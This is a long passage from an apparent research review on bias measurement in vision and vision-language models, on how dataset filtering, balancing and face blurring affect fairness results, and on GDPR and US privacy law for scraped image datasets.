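Oquab and colleagues explain that men often received Possibly-Human labels because the classifier often predicted "beard". That is harmless if the man has a beard, but the test does not check whether he does. The "beard" predictions may also explain why men received fewer Human labels. The probabilities of all the categories add up to 1, so a very high probability for "beard" may leave less than 0.1 for "face". SEER showed the same pattern, with Possibly-Human labels for 60% to 65% of men's images.

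The Crime labels came from two images with bars in the background that looked like prison bars. Oquab and colleagues found no clear pattern of bias against any group, but added that a more thorough evaluation might reveal flaws.

Their caution is justified because the sample is small. If a model makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. DINOv2 gave no animal labels to 2,955 images, so the true rate could be one in 1,000, or higher because most people appear twice and the images are therefore not independent. At one in 1,000, a photo service that processes a million faces a day could give animal labels to a thousand of them. Comparisons between age groups are weaker still. DINOv2 gave a Human label to 88.7% of the images of people over 70, against 82.3% for SEER, but there are only 62 such images, so the difference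 is four images.

The results also depend on the list of categories. The Crime type contains only the word "prison", so a model could associate some faces with theft or drug dealing without the test recording it. The threshold can change the result too. If a classifier gives a face a probability of 0.08 for "gorilla", the prediction counts as harmful at a threshold of 0.05 but not at 0.1. A model that spreads its probability over many categories will look safer than a confident one at the same threshold. For this reason, Goyal and colleagues report results for a range of thresholds.

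A model's rate of harmful labels can depend heavily on the test photos. A second test set contains about 44,000 crops of people from OpenImages MIAP, a collection of everyday scenes. A self-supervised model trained on Instagram images gave few harmful labels on Casual Conversations but was among the worst on MIAP. Meta did not test DINOv2 on MIAP, so its favorable result applies only to close-ups of people facing a camera.

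### FairFace and tests that use written categories

Testers can run a similar test on CLIP-style models without further training, using zero-shot classification. The images usually come from FairFace, a collection of face photos that CommonPool's builders also used to test their face detector. The tester supplies phrases such as "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a thief", then compares how often the model gives each ethnic, age or gender group a wrong or insulting label. OpenAI tested CLIP this way in 2021, and Gadre and colleagues followed its method for their own models.

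The wording has an even larger influence here. If the only phrases are "man", "woman" and "thief", none of them describes a six-year-old boy well, and the model may label some boys "thief". Adding "a photo of a child" would make this less frequent without any change to the model.

Goyal and colleagues object that such tests work only for models that process text, and that measuring accuracy on gender means building a system that predicts people's gender, which is ethically doubtful. They instead compare embeddings directly. For each face in Casual Conversations, they find the most similar faces in another dataset, UTKFace, and count how many have the same gender label. With the best model they tried, about 95% of the matches had the same label for lighter-skinned women and for men of both skin groups, but the figure was ten points lower for darker-skinned women. The two tests that Oquab and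 colleagues ran on DINOv2 would not have detected this kind of difference.

FairFace is still used to test newer models. In *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) used it to test four multilingual models in ten languages. One of these was SigLIP 2, a 2025 Google model whose training included steps to reduce bias. The results for all four models contradicted the expectation that training in many languages leads a model to absorb fewer of any one culture's prejudices.

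Photos of different groups also differ in features unrelated to the people in them. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) points out that dataset builders cannot label and balance every colour and background. A model that reacts to kitchens may therefore seem to react to women if the women in the test photos are more often in kitchens. The paper recommends varying such features deliberately and reporting how much the bias score changes. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead edit only the face in each photo. They conclude that the measured bias also depends critically on the task given to the model.

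### FHIBE, a benchmark built on consent

Many fairness tests have the same privacy problem as the training sets. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 datasets used to test fairness. Most were made from pictures scraped from the web, and their creators had withdrawn seven of them. The people in the Dollar Street dataset agreed to have their homes photographed, but nobody told them that the purpose was AI development.

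Xiang and colleagues at Sony AI published their own dataset, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), in *Nature* in November 2025. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 adults from 81 countries and areas. Three companies recruited people to send in photos of themselves, including old ones. Participants signed a consent form covering the use of their faces in AI testing, and the median payment was 12 times the local minimum wage. They can withdraw at any time and keep the money, and Sony promises to replace their pictures as far as possible.

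*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes a dataset meant to measure how models perform across different people, cameras and surroundings. Participants reported their own pronouns, age, ancestry and skin type, and described the scene and what they were doing. Paid annotators outlined body parts and marked 33 points on each body. To protect bystanders, Sony used an image generator to paint over them, along with number plates and bank cards, then checked every picture by hand.

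Consent was hard to verify. The companies delivered 28,703 images, and Sony rejected 5,855 for problems with consent or copyright forms. It removed another 3,848 because the person who sent the picture might not have been the person in it. Checkers then searched for a random 400 of the remaining 2,017 people and found photos of 14 of them online. They removed those 14, but the same rate would mean about 57 more among the people they did not check. Xiang and colleagues suspect that fair pay contributed to the problem by making false submissions more profitable.

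The researchers used FHIBE to test existing models on eight tasks, including finding faces, outlining people and checking whether two photos show the same person. The models tended to do best on people under 30, people with lighter skin and those of Asian ancestry, and worst on people over 50, people with darker skin and those of African ancestry. But the pattern varied between models. Among combinations of pronouns, skin type and ancestry, the face detector RetinaFace did worst on men with skin type II and African ancestry, while MTCNN did worst on men with type IV and European ancestry.

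The detailed labels helped explain some of the differences. Dooley and colleagues had found that damage to an image usually affected face detection more for men than for women. In FHIBE, RetinaFace also did worse on people who use "he", and a lack of visible hair was one of the significant factors. Men without visible hair were often bald, which made their faces harder to detect, while women without visible hair usually wore a close-fitting head covering that left the outline of the face clear.

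Models that detect people in pictures did better on darker skin in FHIBE but on lighter skin in FACET, a set of 31,702 images collected without consent. For one of these models, Xiang and colleagues traced the conflicting results to how much of the body was visible. When they included only pictures that showed most of the body, the difference between skin types was no longer statistically significant. Without this check, a developer using either dataset could have tried to correct the wrong bias.

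Xiang and colleagues also tested two older models that combine images and text. They gave CLIP a choice of phrases that described the person as male, female or neither. It chose a gender-neutral phrase for 69% of people who use "he" but only 38% of those who use "she", as if men were the default. It also linked people of African or Asian ancestry with rural scenes, though some of those photos may really have been rural. In a better-controlled experiment, hiding the person made CLIP more accurate at recognising indoor scenes and less accurate with outdoor ones, so it apparently treated a person as a sign of being outdoors. This effect was strongest for people of African ancestry.

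The second model, BLIP-2, answers questions about pictures. When the researchers asked about people's occupations, its answers included "prostitute", "drug dealer" and "thief", and varied with people's pronouns and ancestry. When they asked what crime someone had committed, it gave toxic answers more often for people with darker skin, people of African or Asian ancestry and people who use "he". A label test with "prison" as its only crime category would not have detected this. CLIP and BLIP-2 date from 2021 and 2023, so the results are weak evidence about the newest models.

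FHIBE is much more varied than Casual Conversations but less varied than web photos. Its subjects tend to stand close to the camera and in the middle of the picture, so it can't measure how models treat the small background faces that CommonPool's detector missed. Many models also scored higher on it than on scraped datasets. FHIBE contains no children, and only 4.4% of its images come from Europe and 0.3% from low-income countries. When Xiang and colleagues grouped people by their combination of pronouns, age, detailed ancestry and skin type, the median group had nine images.

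Collecting the original 28,703 images cost about $308,500, or $10.75 each, plus about $450,000 for checking, legal work and software. That is affordable for a test set, but at $10.75 per image, a training set the size of DataComp-1B would cost about $15 billion.

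## How filtering and balancing choices change the fairness results

Curation determines which people and places appear in a model's training data, so it can change fairness results even when the model's design stays the same. The best evidence comes from studies that trained the same model on different selections from one pool of images. Comparing published models takes less work, but those models usually differ in design and training as well as in data.

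### Whose images the CLIP score discards

The most common filter for captioned images keeps an image-caption pair if its CLIP score is above a cut-off. Suppose a wedding photo appears on two websites, once with the caption "bride and groom outside the church" and once with an equally accurate caption in Yoruba. The English pair scores 0.27 and the Yoruba pair 0.17. A cut-off of 0.243 keeps the first and discards the second, because OpenAI's CLIP was trained on English captions and scores Yoruba ones unreliably.

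These scores are invented, but 0.243 is the real cut-off that keeps the top 30% of CommonPool. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) applied this cut-off to the smallest version of the pool, which Hong's later privacy audit also used. The paper compared groups by pass rate, the share of a group's pairs that the filter keeps.

Language strongly affected which pairs passed the filter. Software identified 35.5% of a sample of captions as English, and 48% of those pairs passed. Since 30% of all pairs pass, about 20% of pairs in other languages must pass, and English must rise to about 57% of the filtered set. Spanish, Dutch and French had the highest pass rates among the other common languages. Pairs from Western websites also passed more often than pairs from elsewhere, though the gap was smaller when Hong and colleagues compared only English text.

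To study the people in the pictures, the team ran Amazon's Rekognition on 100,000 images and used the roughly 11,000 that contained exactly one face. Before filtering, there were 142 male faces for every 100 female ones. Afterwards there were 164. These figures and the reported difference of 3.8 points imply pass rates of about 28.6% for male faces and 24.8% for female faces:

142 × 28.6 / 24.8 ≈ 164

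Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, because the filter discards a larger share of a group that was already smaller. They repeated the test with a second method, which labels a face by comparing its CLIP embedding with those of portraits whose subjects stated their own gender and race. The difference was smaller, with pass rates of 27.6% and 24.9%.

Among people who looked younger than 20, female faces were more common than male faces and passed the filter more often. Both patterns reversed among people who looked older.

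Captions that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed the filter much less often than captions with other identity words. Captions with "queen" or "valentines" passed more often if they mentioned women than if they mentioned men, while the reverse was true of captions with "technology" or "career". The filter, which is meant to measure how well a caption describes its picture, apparently also favors pairs that match a stereotype.

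The results for race fit the idea of exclusion amplification less well. About two thirds of the faces were labeled White, yet the filter discarded White faces at a higher rate than Latino or Black ones. Asian faces had the highest discard rate and Black faces the lowest. The race labels came only from the CLIP-based method, so they may differ from how the people would describe themselves.

These results don't prove that CLIP rejects a picture because of who is in it. Some groups may appear more often on websites with careful alt-text, and even a neutral filter would then favour them. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this. They also trained no models, so their study measures who is filtered out of the data but not how this affects a model trained on it.

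### English-only data and poorer households

In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) measured that loss for language. They trained SigLIP, Google's CLIP-style model, on three versions of WebLI, Google's collection of image-caption pairs from the web. The first version contained only pairs with English captions, the second contained pairs in all languages, and the third contained the same images as the second, with every caption machine-translated into English. They trained three models per version to measure how much results varied by chance, and each model processed 10 billion pairs.

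The table gives the percentage of correct answers without labelled examples. GeoDE is the set of object photos from six world regions, and the landmarks come from 84 countries.

| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| GeoDE | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| Landmarks | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |

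The English-only model did best on ImageNet and worst on the three geographically diverse tests. It also misidentified landmarks, for instance mistaking the Milad Tower in Iran for the CN Tower in Canada.

Most of the effect on Dollar Street is in the differences between income groups, which the average doesn't show. The English-only model recognised 62.4% of objects in the richest homes and 29.9% in the poorest, where the monthly income was below $200. The gap was 32.5 points, compared with 27.4 for the model trained on translated captions. It may have narrowed partly because accuracy fell in the richest homes, since accuracy fell for homes in Europe and North America while it rose in Africa and South America. These scores are lower than those Meta reports for its models because the test works differently.

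Pouget and colleagues write that both global datasets beat the English one by a significant margin on these tests. On Dollar Street, only the translated version does. The untranslated version's lead of 0.3 points is within the range of chance. The test's category names are in English, which puts a model trained partly on other languages at a disadvantage.

Another experiment removed that disadvantage by using no text. The team gave each model's image network 25 example photos per country from GeoDE, then tested how well it could identify where other photos came from. The English-only network was right 23% of the time, and the other two were right about 37% of the time. Training on global data had therefore made the image network better at telling places apart, whatever language the captions were in.

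The loss on ImageNet is avoidable. Mixing five parts English-only data with one part translated global data gave an ImageNet accuracy of 70.3%, practically the same as with English alone, and raised landmark accuracy from 43.8% to 46.4%. Training on the global data first and switching to English for the last sixth of the run gave 70.3% on ImageNet and 45.9% on landmarks. These comparisons cover landmarks, so they don't show how much of the improvement for poor households would remain.

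A filter that scores image-caption pairs does not have to favour English. Pouget and colleagues built one from a model trained on global data. The filter discarded about 60% of the pairs, and the translated dataset still beat the English one on Dollar Street, GeoDE and landmarks.

Gadre and colleagues found that raising the CLIP-score cut-off also raises the share of English captions, so a builder can unintentionally end up with a mostly English dataset. They judged filters by average accuracy over a range of tests, with ImageNet prominent among them. On Dollar Street, models with higher average accuracy had a larger accuracy gap between the poorest homes and the rest, though GeoDE did not show the same trend. Choosing the filter with the best average accuracy may therefore widen the income gap.

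### Larger datasets

The evidence is mixed on whether collecting more data, which could include more kinds of people, makes models fairer. Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, tested 14 published CLIP models trained on either LAION-400M or the English part of LAION-5B, which has about two billion image-text pairs. They used 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had agreed to take part, stated their own race and gender, and all wore the same grey T-shirt.

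Each model had to assign one of eight labels to every portrait. Only "human being" was harmless. The others were "animal", three kinds of ape, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The table shows how often one type of smaller model, ViT-B-16, assigned "criminal".

| Group | Trained on 400 million pairs | Trained on 2 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 89% | 49% |
| Latino men | 84% | 38% |
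| White men | 63% | 27% |
| Asian men | 42% | 10% |
| Black women | 44% | 33% |
| Latina women | 21% | 14% |
| White women | 13% | 21% |
| Asian women | 7% | 2% |

More data helped almost every group in the smaller models, although a model that labels half of all Black men "criminal" is still very bad. In the larger models, more data had the opposite effect, increasing how often they chose "criminal" by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. These figures appear to be percentage points, as the matching figures for the smaller models are.

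This contrast, which has attracted attention, rests on little evidence. Only three of the 14 models are large, and all three have the same design. Two of them were trained on the smaller dataset and, judging by their names, are copies saved one pass apart in a single training run. The result for large models therefore compares two training runs. The datasets also differ in more than size. LAION used a cut-off of 0.3 for the smaller one and 0.28 for the larger, so the larger one includes pairs that matched less well.

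An earlier test of a single model design, in *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), showed the same trend as the large models. Training on the bigger dataset raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.5 points and multiplied "criminal" labels for Black men by five. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) studied a subtler bias, the habit of judging people's character by their faces. The larger a CLIP model's training set, the more closely the structure of this bias resembled that found in humans.

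A much broader comparison gives a more favourable view of size. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models trained on 24 datasets for their reliance on shortcuts. In one test, the model decides whether a celebrity has blond hair. Few of the blond people are men, so a model that has learned to link blond hair with women will do badly on blond men. In the other test, the model tells city cars from country cars in artificial pictures, some of which show a country car on a city street or next to a traffic light. The score is worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination, such as blond men, that the model handles worst.

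Models trained on more data tended to have higher worst-group accuracy, with a correlation of 0.57 for hair and 0.41 for cars. Model size was more weakly correlated with worst-group accuracy, at 0.48 for hair and 0.05 for cars.

These results need not contradict those for "criminal" labels, because a model can stop relying on backgrounds and still link some faces with crime. But they are a good reason to distrust comparisons between two models. Sarridis and colleagues list four CLIP models trained on the same two billion LAION pairs. From the smallest model to the largest, worst-group accuracy on cars was 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%. Since accuracy varied this much among models trained on the same data, a difference between any two models may have little to do with their data.

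### What the data contain

The contents of a dataset may predict bias better than its size does. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to find about 200 million people in 108 million of that dataset's images and label their perceived gender and race. The software labelled about 42% as men and 35% as women, with the rest unclear or mixed.

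The team then searched the captions for 63 words related to crime. Men appeared with these words 57% more often than their share of the dataset would suggest, people perceived as Black 51% more often, and people perceived as Middle Eastern about three times as often. White and East Asian people appeared with them 22% less often.

To see whether models pick up such patterns, Girrbach and colleagues took 2,261 words for roles and occupations, such as "sailor". For each word, they compared the share of women in the pictures whose captions contained it with how strongly CLIP models trained on the dataset linked the word to images of women or men. A linear fit explained between 57% and 71% of the variation, depending on which photos they used for the test. It explained about 64% for two versions of Stable Diffusion trained on related data.

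The paper describes this as predicting 60–70% of the models' gender bias from the data. This does not show that fixing the data would remove that much of the bias. The gender split among sailors, or among nurses, is probably similar across most large web collections, so counts from a different dataset might predict the same models' bias nearly as well. The same analysis for race was inconclusive because too few captions mentioning a given role were paired with pictures of people who were not white.

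### Balancing men and women

Changing the data and retraining is a stronger test of cause and effect. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, did this with more than 150 models at Google DeepMind. They distinguish two problems. Representation bias means that one group is more common than another, or that a model leans towards one without evidence. Association bias means that a label goes with one group more than another:

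association bias = |share of men's images with the label − share of women's images with the label|

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures of men, 100 of them pilots, and 1,000 pictures of women, 20 of them pilots. The association bias for "pilot" is 10% − 2% = 8 points. Discarding four out of five pictures of male pilots leaves 20 among 920 pictures of men, or 2.2%, so the bias almost disappears. The builder then has to drop some pictures of women to keep the totals equal.

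Doing this for many occupations at once is harder because each deletion affects several totals. The team's algorithm gives every image-caption pair a weight between 0 and 1, which is its chance of staying in the dataset. It looks for weights that make gender independent of every occupation while keeping as many pairs as possible. In these experiments it kept about 90%. MetaCLIP's concept balancing, by contrast, limits how many pictures are selected for each word, regardless of who is in them.

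The algorithm reduced both kinds of bias, but the timing of the balancing affected them differently. Representation bias depended mostly on the last data a model was trained on, so balancing only the final tenth of training corrected much of it. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, so a developer who wants to weaken the link between women and nursing needs balanced data from the start.

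Even after the data is balanced, a model may link pilots with men because cockpits look like machinery, which it has linked with men elsewhere. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tried to break such indirect links by also balancing related objects, such as computers and briefcases. This reduced representation bias but made association bias worse, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy all the conditions at once.

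In the largest comparison, the team trained SigLIP on 10 billion pairs with and without balancing. They then used a random picture of a man and a random picture of a woman to test which person each model would match to a given occupation. For the occupation with the strongest bias, they report the difference between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman.

| Source of the test pictures | Without balancing | With balancing |
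|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP, everyday scenes | 28.4 | 20.5 |

A difference of 38.8 points means the model chose one gender about 69% of the time, and 29.9 points means about 65%. The improvement is real, but someone using the model would hardly notice it. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing helps but is not enough to make a model behave fairly.

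Balancing the data caused little loss of accuracy. In earlier, smaller models, it improved image classification but made the models worse at matching pictures with captions, because it had removed many pictures of people. In the large SigLIP model, which was trained on better-filtered data, both tasks improved slightly, with ImageNet accuracy rising from 77.0% to 77.5%.

Google later applied de-biasing filters to the training data of SigLIP 2. The paper *SigLIP 2* (2025) attributes the model's more balanced quality across cultures to these filters and to multilingual data. It also compares how strongly different models associate random objects with a gender. But the model also introduced several new training methods, so a comparison with its predecessor can't show how much the filters contributed. The multilingual audit by Al Sahili and colleagues, which included SigLIP 2, also gives reason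 for caution.

The 194-model comparison shows no sign of a similar benefit from balancing concepts by caption. On the car test, models trained on MetaCLIP's 400 million balanced pairs averaged 47.5% worst-group accuracy, compared with 60.3% for those trained on LAION-400M. The scores varied too widely within each set of models to show that balancing did harm.

### Curated or uncurated data

Two groups at Meta reached apparently opposite conclusions about curation. *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*, the 2022 paper on SEER, argues that a model trained on billions of random internet images is fairer, less harmful and less biased. A year later, DINOv2, which was trained on curated data, beat SEER for every income group and region on Dollar Street.

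The SEER paper compares its model with models trained on human labels or on datasets such as ImageNet, whose images mostly show a single centered object. It does not compare random web images with a large, varied selection from the web, so DINOv2's results do not contradict its original claim. They are, however, evidence against the broader idea that curation itself makes models less fair.

They don't settle that broader question, because SEER and DINOv2 also differ in architecture, size, training method and source of images. The test may also favour DINOv2's data, because the Dollar Street categories it uses all come from ImageNet, which shaped most of LVD-142M. A clean comparison would train the same model design separately on the raw pool and on the curated selection, as Vo and colleagues did to measure accuracy, and then run the fairness tests on both models.

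Sarridis and colleagues compared models trained on datasets of around two billion pairs. On the car test, models trained on a highly filtered dataset averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy, and models trained on one they describe as unfiltered averaged 54.1%. They call this 25-point gap "attributable to curation alone", but the two averages cover different model designs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of curation.

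Their table contains a closer comparison, between an unfiltered and a filtered billion-pair dataset that both come from CommonPool. Models trained on either dataset averaged 62.0% on cars. On hair colour, models trained on the filtered data scored 81.1%, against 52.7% for the unfiltered data. But they also scored 23 points higher on ImageNet, so they were stronger models in general, and something besides the filtering may again have differed.

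On present evidence, it is more useful to ask what a filter removes than whether a dataset has been curated. In a well-controlled experiment, dropping non-English captions made results worse for poorer households. DINOv2's builders selected images without looking at captions, so their selection could not do harm in that way.

### Race and gender after training on blurred faces

Blurring is also a curation choice, and a model that has seen few clear faces might be unable to sort people by race or gender. Gadre and colleagues tested this on their best model trained on CommonPool with faces blurred. They compared it with their best model from the track that allowed outside data, which had also trained on four other image collections whose faces were not blurred. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

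| Test | Blurred CommonPool images | With unblurred outside images |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace, white or non-white | 86.4 | 76.5 |
| FairFace, gender | 91.7 | 93.9 |
| FairFace, age in nine bands | 34.3 | 33.8 |
| UTKFace, white or non-white | 86.2 | 86.1 |
| UTKFace, gender | 93.8 | 95.5 |
| UTKFace, age | 39.5 | 38.6 |

Gadre and colleagues say the models trained on blurred faces still perform significantly above chance. This is clearly true for gender, and it is also true for age, since random guessing among nine age bands would be right about 11% of the time.

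The race result on FairFace is much weaker than it looks. According to *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020), FairFace has seven race groups, and its makers aimed to balance them. Only one of the seven is white. If the groups were exactly equal, a program that always answered "non-white" would be right 6/7 of the time, or 85.7%. The blurred model's 86.4% is barely better, and the other model's 76.5% is worse. The real groups are not exactly equal, so this baseline could be off by a few points.

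A separate test gives better evidence that the blurred model responds to race or something correlated with it. The model could label each face with a race and gender, such as "indian man", or with "thief", "criminal" or "suspicious person". On FairFace, it gave a crime-related label to 4.4% of Black people, 8.6% of East Asian people and 24.3% of white people. Adding the outside data raised the figure to 18.4% for Black people and lowered it to 16.8% for white people.

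Gadre and colleagues suggest three explanations for what the model learned. One is that the detector missed some faces. In the test of the detector, 1.5% of images had a clearly visible face left unblurred. At that rate, their training set of 1.4 billion pairs would contain about 21 million such images. Many of the missed faces were small, but that is still a lot of images from which to learn what men and women look like.

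Another explanation is that the model learned from hair, clothes and bodies, which the captions would often pair with words such as "woman" or "boy". Hair is probably the most useful of these on the test, because FairFace photos are close crops that show little clothing. The third explanation is that the model used skin colour, which is still visible after blurring. Skin colour could help with race but is little help with gender. All three explanations are plausible, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

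The mistakes suggest that blurring removed some of the cues the model uses to tell men from women. The model labelled about 21% of Black men, 19% of East Asian men and 17% of Southeast Asian men as women, compared with 9% of white men. It rarely labelled women as men. With the unblurred outside data, accuracy rose for men in every group, by up to 9.9 points, but fell by 6.2 points for Black women. Beards and jawlines lie inside the blurred area, so losing them might make men harder to recognise. But the outside collections also brought in different people and captions, which could also explain the improvement for men.

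A valid test of blurring requires two models that differ only in whether the faces in their training images were blurred. Gadre and colleagues trained such pairs to measure how much blurring reduces accuracy, but for these pairs they report only ImageNet accuracy and an average over all tests. A useful next step would be to run FairFace on the same pairs and compare the results across groups, which would take little compute.

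Blurring could also protect some groups better than others. A detector that misses more faces with darker skin leaves more of them visible, and the methods for hiding a face may not work equally well on everyone. *FairDeFace* (2025) presents a set of tests for this, covering two genders and four race groups. It identifies only one earlier study of the subject, which looked at privacy alone and at a single type of method.

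### Counting people whose faces are hidden

Blurring faces makes it harder to measure which groups appear in a dataset. The 2024 study of CLIP filtering could count men and women only because Rekognition could examine their faces. On well-blurred images, the same software would find few faces, mainly those the blurring had missed. These tend to be small and may belong disproportionately to certain groups, so the count would be misleading.

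Auditors could look at the whole person instead, as Girrbach and colleagues did in LAION-400M. Even with faces visible, their software left more than half of the people without a race label. When most of a person was hidden, it sometimes inferred gender from clothing. If faces were blurred, it would have to rely on such clues much more often.

Guessing the gender of people with blurred faces from their clothing would be a serious problem for measuring stereotypes. Suppose the software labels every building worker in a hard hat and overalls a man. The audit will then show no women on building sites, whether or not the dataset contains any. Anyone who balanced the dataset using those labels would be correcting for the software's assumptions.

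CommonPool's auditors can avoid the problem by downloading the images without blurring, as long as the links work. Outsiders can't do that with a private dataset, or with one that its builders distribute only in blurred form. The builders could count the people before blurring and publish the totals. That would let others check the dataset's balance without seeing anyone's face, but the builders would have to run software that labels millions of people by race and gender. Girrbach and colleagues considered their own labels sensitive enough to release only on request, to researchers who accept terms of use.

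## What data protection law requires, and alternatives to blurring

Even if a dataset builder blurs every face perfectly, whether they may use a stranger's picture at all depends on the law, and several laws can apply to one dataset. On the 168 CommonPool résumés that Hong and colleagues matched to real people, the most common addresses were in India and the United States, with a substantial number in the EU. The American addresses were in 15 states, including California and Oregon.

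### When a photo is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This definition normally excludes a photo of a plough, but it includes a photo of a recognisable face even without a name, because someone who knows the person could supply one. A photo of an empty house is also personal data if the file includes the owner's name and the house's coordinates.

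The GDPR's definition of personal data makes no exception for public information. In its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, lists pictures among the data that identify people directly. According to the draft, neither posting something on an open web page nor the lack of a robots.txt file counts as consent to scraping. The draft covers only private organisations that scrape for generative AI, but the same GDPR articles apply to someone training a classifier.

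The GDPR has stricter rules for biometric data. An ordinary photo counts as biometric data only when software processes it to establish or confirm who someone is, for example by computing a faceprint. A face detector that draws a box around a face does not establish or confirm whose face it is.

The GDPR applies to organisations based in the EU, and to others if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. LAION is based in Germany, so it is covered. CommonPool's builders worked mostly at American universities, which makes their position less clear, but a European company that trains on CommonPool has its own obligations. In the EDPB's view, the scraper and a developer who reuses the data are each responsible, in principle, for what they do with it. LAION's defence that it hosts no images is weaker under the GDPR, because a caption with a child's name is itself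 personal data.

### "Publicly available" information in California and Oregon

California and Oregon start from a similar definition but exempt much public information. The California Consumer Privacy Act exempts information that a business reasonably believes the person made available to the general public, or that comes from widely distributed media. It also exempts information passed on by someone to whom the person disclosed it without restricting the audience. Oregon's Consumer Privacy Act exempts information from widely distributed media and information that an organisation reasonably understood the person to have lawfully made public.

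If a woman posts a hiking photo of herself on an open blog, California's and Oregon's laws would probably both exempt it. If she sends it to a friend, who then posts it, California's rule about disclosure may still exempt it, but Oregon's law has no matching clause. If a stranger photographs her on the trail and uploads the picture, she has made nothing public herself, and a dataset builder would have to argue that the website is widely distributed media.

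A crawler records where it found a picture, which is not enough to distinguish these cases. Hong and colleagues point out that the person who uploads a picture is often not the person in it. They argue that lawmakers should narrow what counts as "publicly available" information to limit indiscriminate scraping.

California's exemption does not cover biometric information that a business collects without the person's knowledge. The law applies only to for-profit businesses above certain sizes, so it does not bind a university that builds a dataset. Oregon's law also covers many nonprofits. Unlike the GDPR and California's law, it classes children's information as sensitive.

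### Whether a blurred photo is anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. The test is whether anyone could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. In July 2026 the EDPB published draft guidelines on applying this test. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), information is anonymous if it does not relate to an individual, or if the individual is neither identified nor identifiable.

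Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the draft guidelines follow *EDPS v SRB*, a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another.

A blurred photo in CommonPool fails this test because the same row of the table links to the original, which takes seconds to open. Removing the link would not help if the caption names the person. Even without the link or a name, a shirt number or shop sign may be enough to identify them. If the photo shows a stranger in a plain coat, with no text or clue to the location, a recipient who has only the blurred file could reasonably call it anonymous. It would still be personal data for a dataset builder who kept the original.

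Blurring also comes too late to avoid the GDPR altogether, because the script must first download the unblurred picture. Its main legal value is as a safeguard that a builder can cite when justifying the use of the data.

### The case for legitimate interest

Anyone who handles personal data under the GDPR needs a legal basis. Consent is impractical for a web crawl, since the builder has no contact with the people in the pictures, and the EDPB accepts that it would most probably not apply. Private developers usually rely on legitimate interest instead, which has three conditions:

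- The developer or someone else has a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, such as building an image search service.
- The processing is necessary, meaning that no equally effective but less intrusive method would do.
- The interests and rights of the people in the data do not outweigh the developer's interest.

Developers argue that a model learns general patterns from millions of pictures and does not need any particular person's identity. Meta adds that its models need European data to reflect European languages and cultures. The experiments on English-only data partly support Meta's claim, because leaving out other languages made a model worse at recognising objects in poorer households. But they concerned captions and places, so they do not show that a developer needs clear pictures of people.

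In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne, Germany, refused a consumer group's urgent request to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court found that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective alternative. Meta had told its users about the training and let them object, which is harder for someone who crawls the open web to do.

Critics reply that people could not have expected a photo from 2012 to end up in a training set, and that they can't object to something they don't know about. The EDPB gives weight to both points in its draft. It asks developers to leave out websites used mainly by minors and those whose operators clearly oppose scraping, and to filter out details with a recognisable format, such as phone and social security numbers. CommonPool's builders had no such filters, and the dataset included images of bank cards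 and passports.

The law firm Reed Smith concludes in *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* (2026) that developers who filter, offer opt-outs, publish lists of scraped sites and limit memorization are significantly more likely to pass the balancing test. The EDPB calls it good practice to publish the addresses of scraped pages in searchable form. CommonPool's table does roughly this, but in an image dataset such a table also helps strangers find people. Publishing only the domain names would carry much less risk.

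Photos can also reveal health, religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation, and the GDPR generally forbids processing such data unless a specific exception applies. The EDPB suggests that a 2019 court ruling on search engines may help developers who collect this data incidentally. Under that ruling, an operator is accountable for sensitive material within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Developers would still need measures to keep such data out and stop it from spreading, and the EDPB wants each case judged separately.

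### When a trained model contains personal data

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that a model trained on personal data cannot be assumed to be anonymous just because it is a file of numbers. It is anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract that data from it directly, or obtain it through queries, even by accident, is insignificant. The summary sets no percentage for "insignificant" and leaves the assessment to national authorities.

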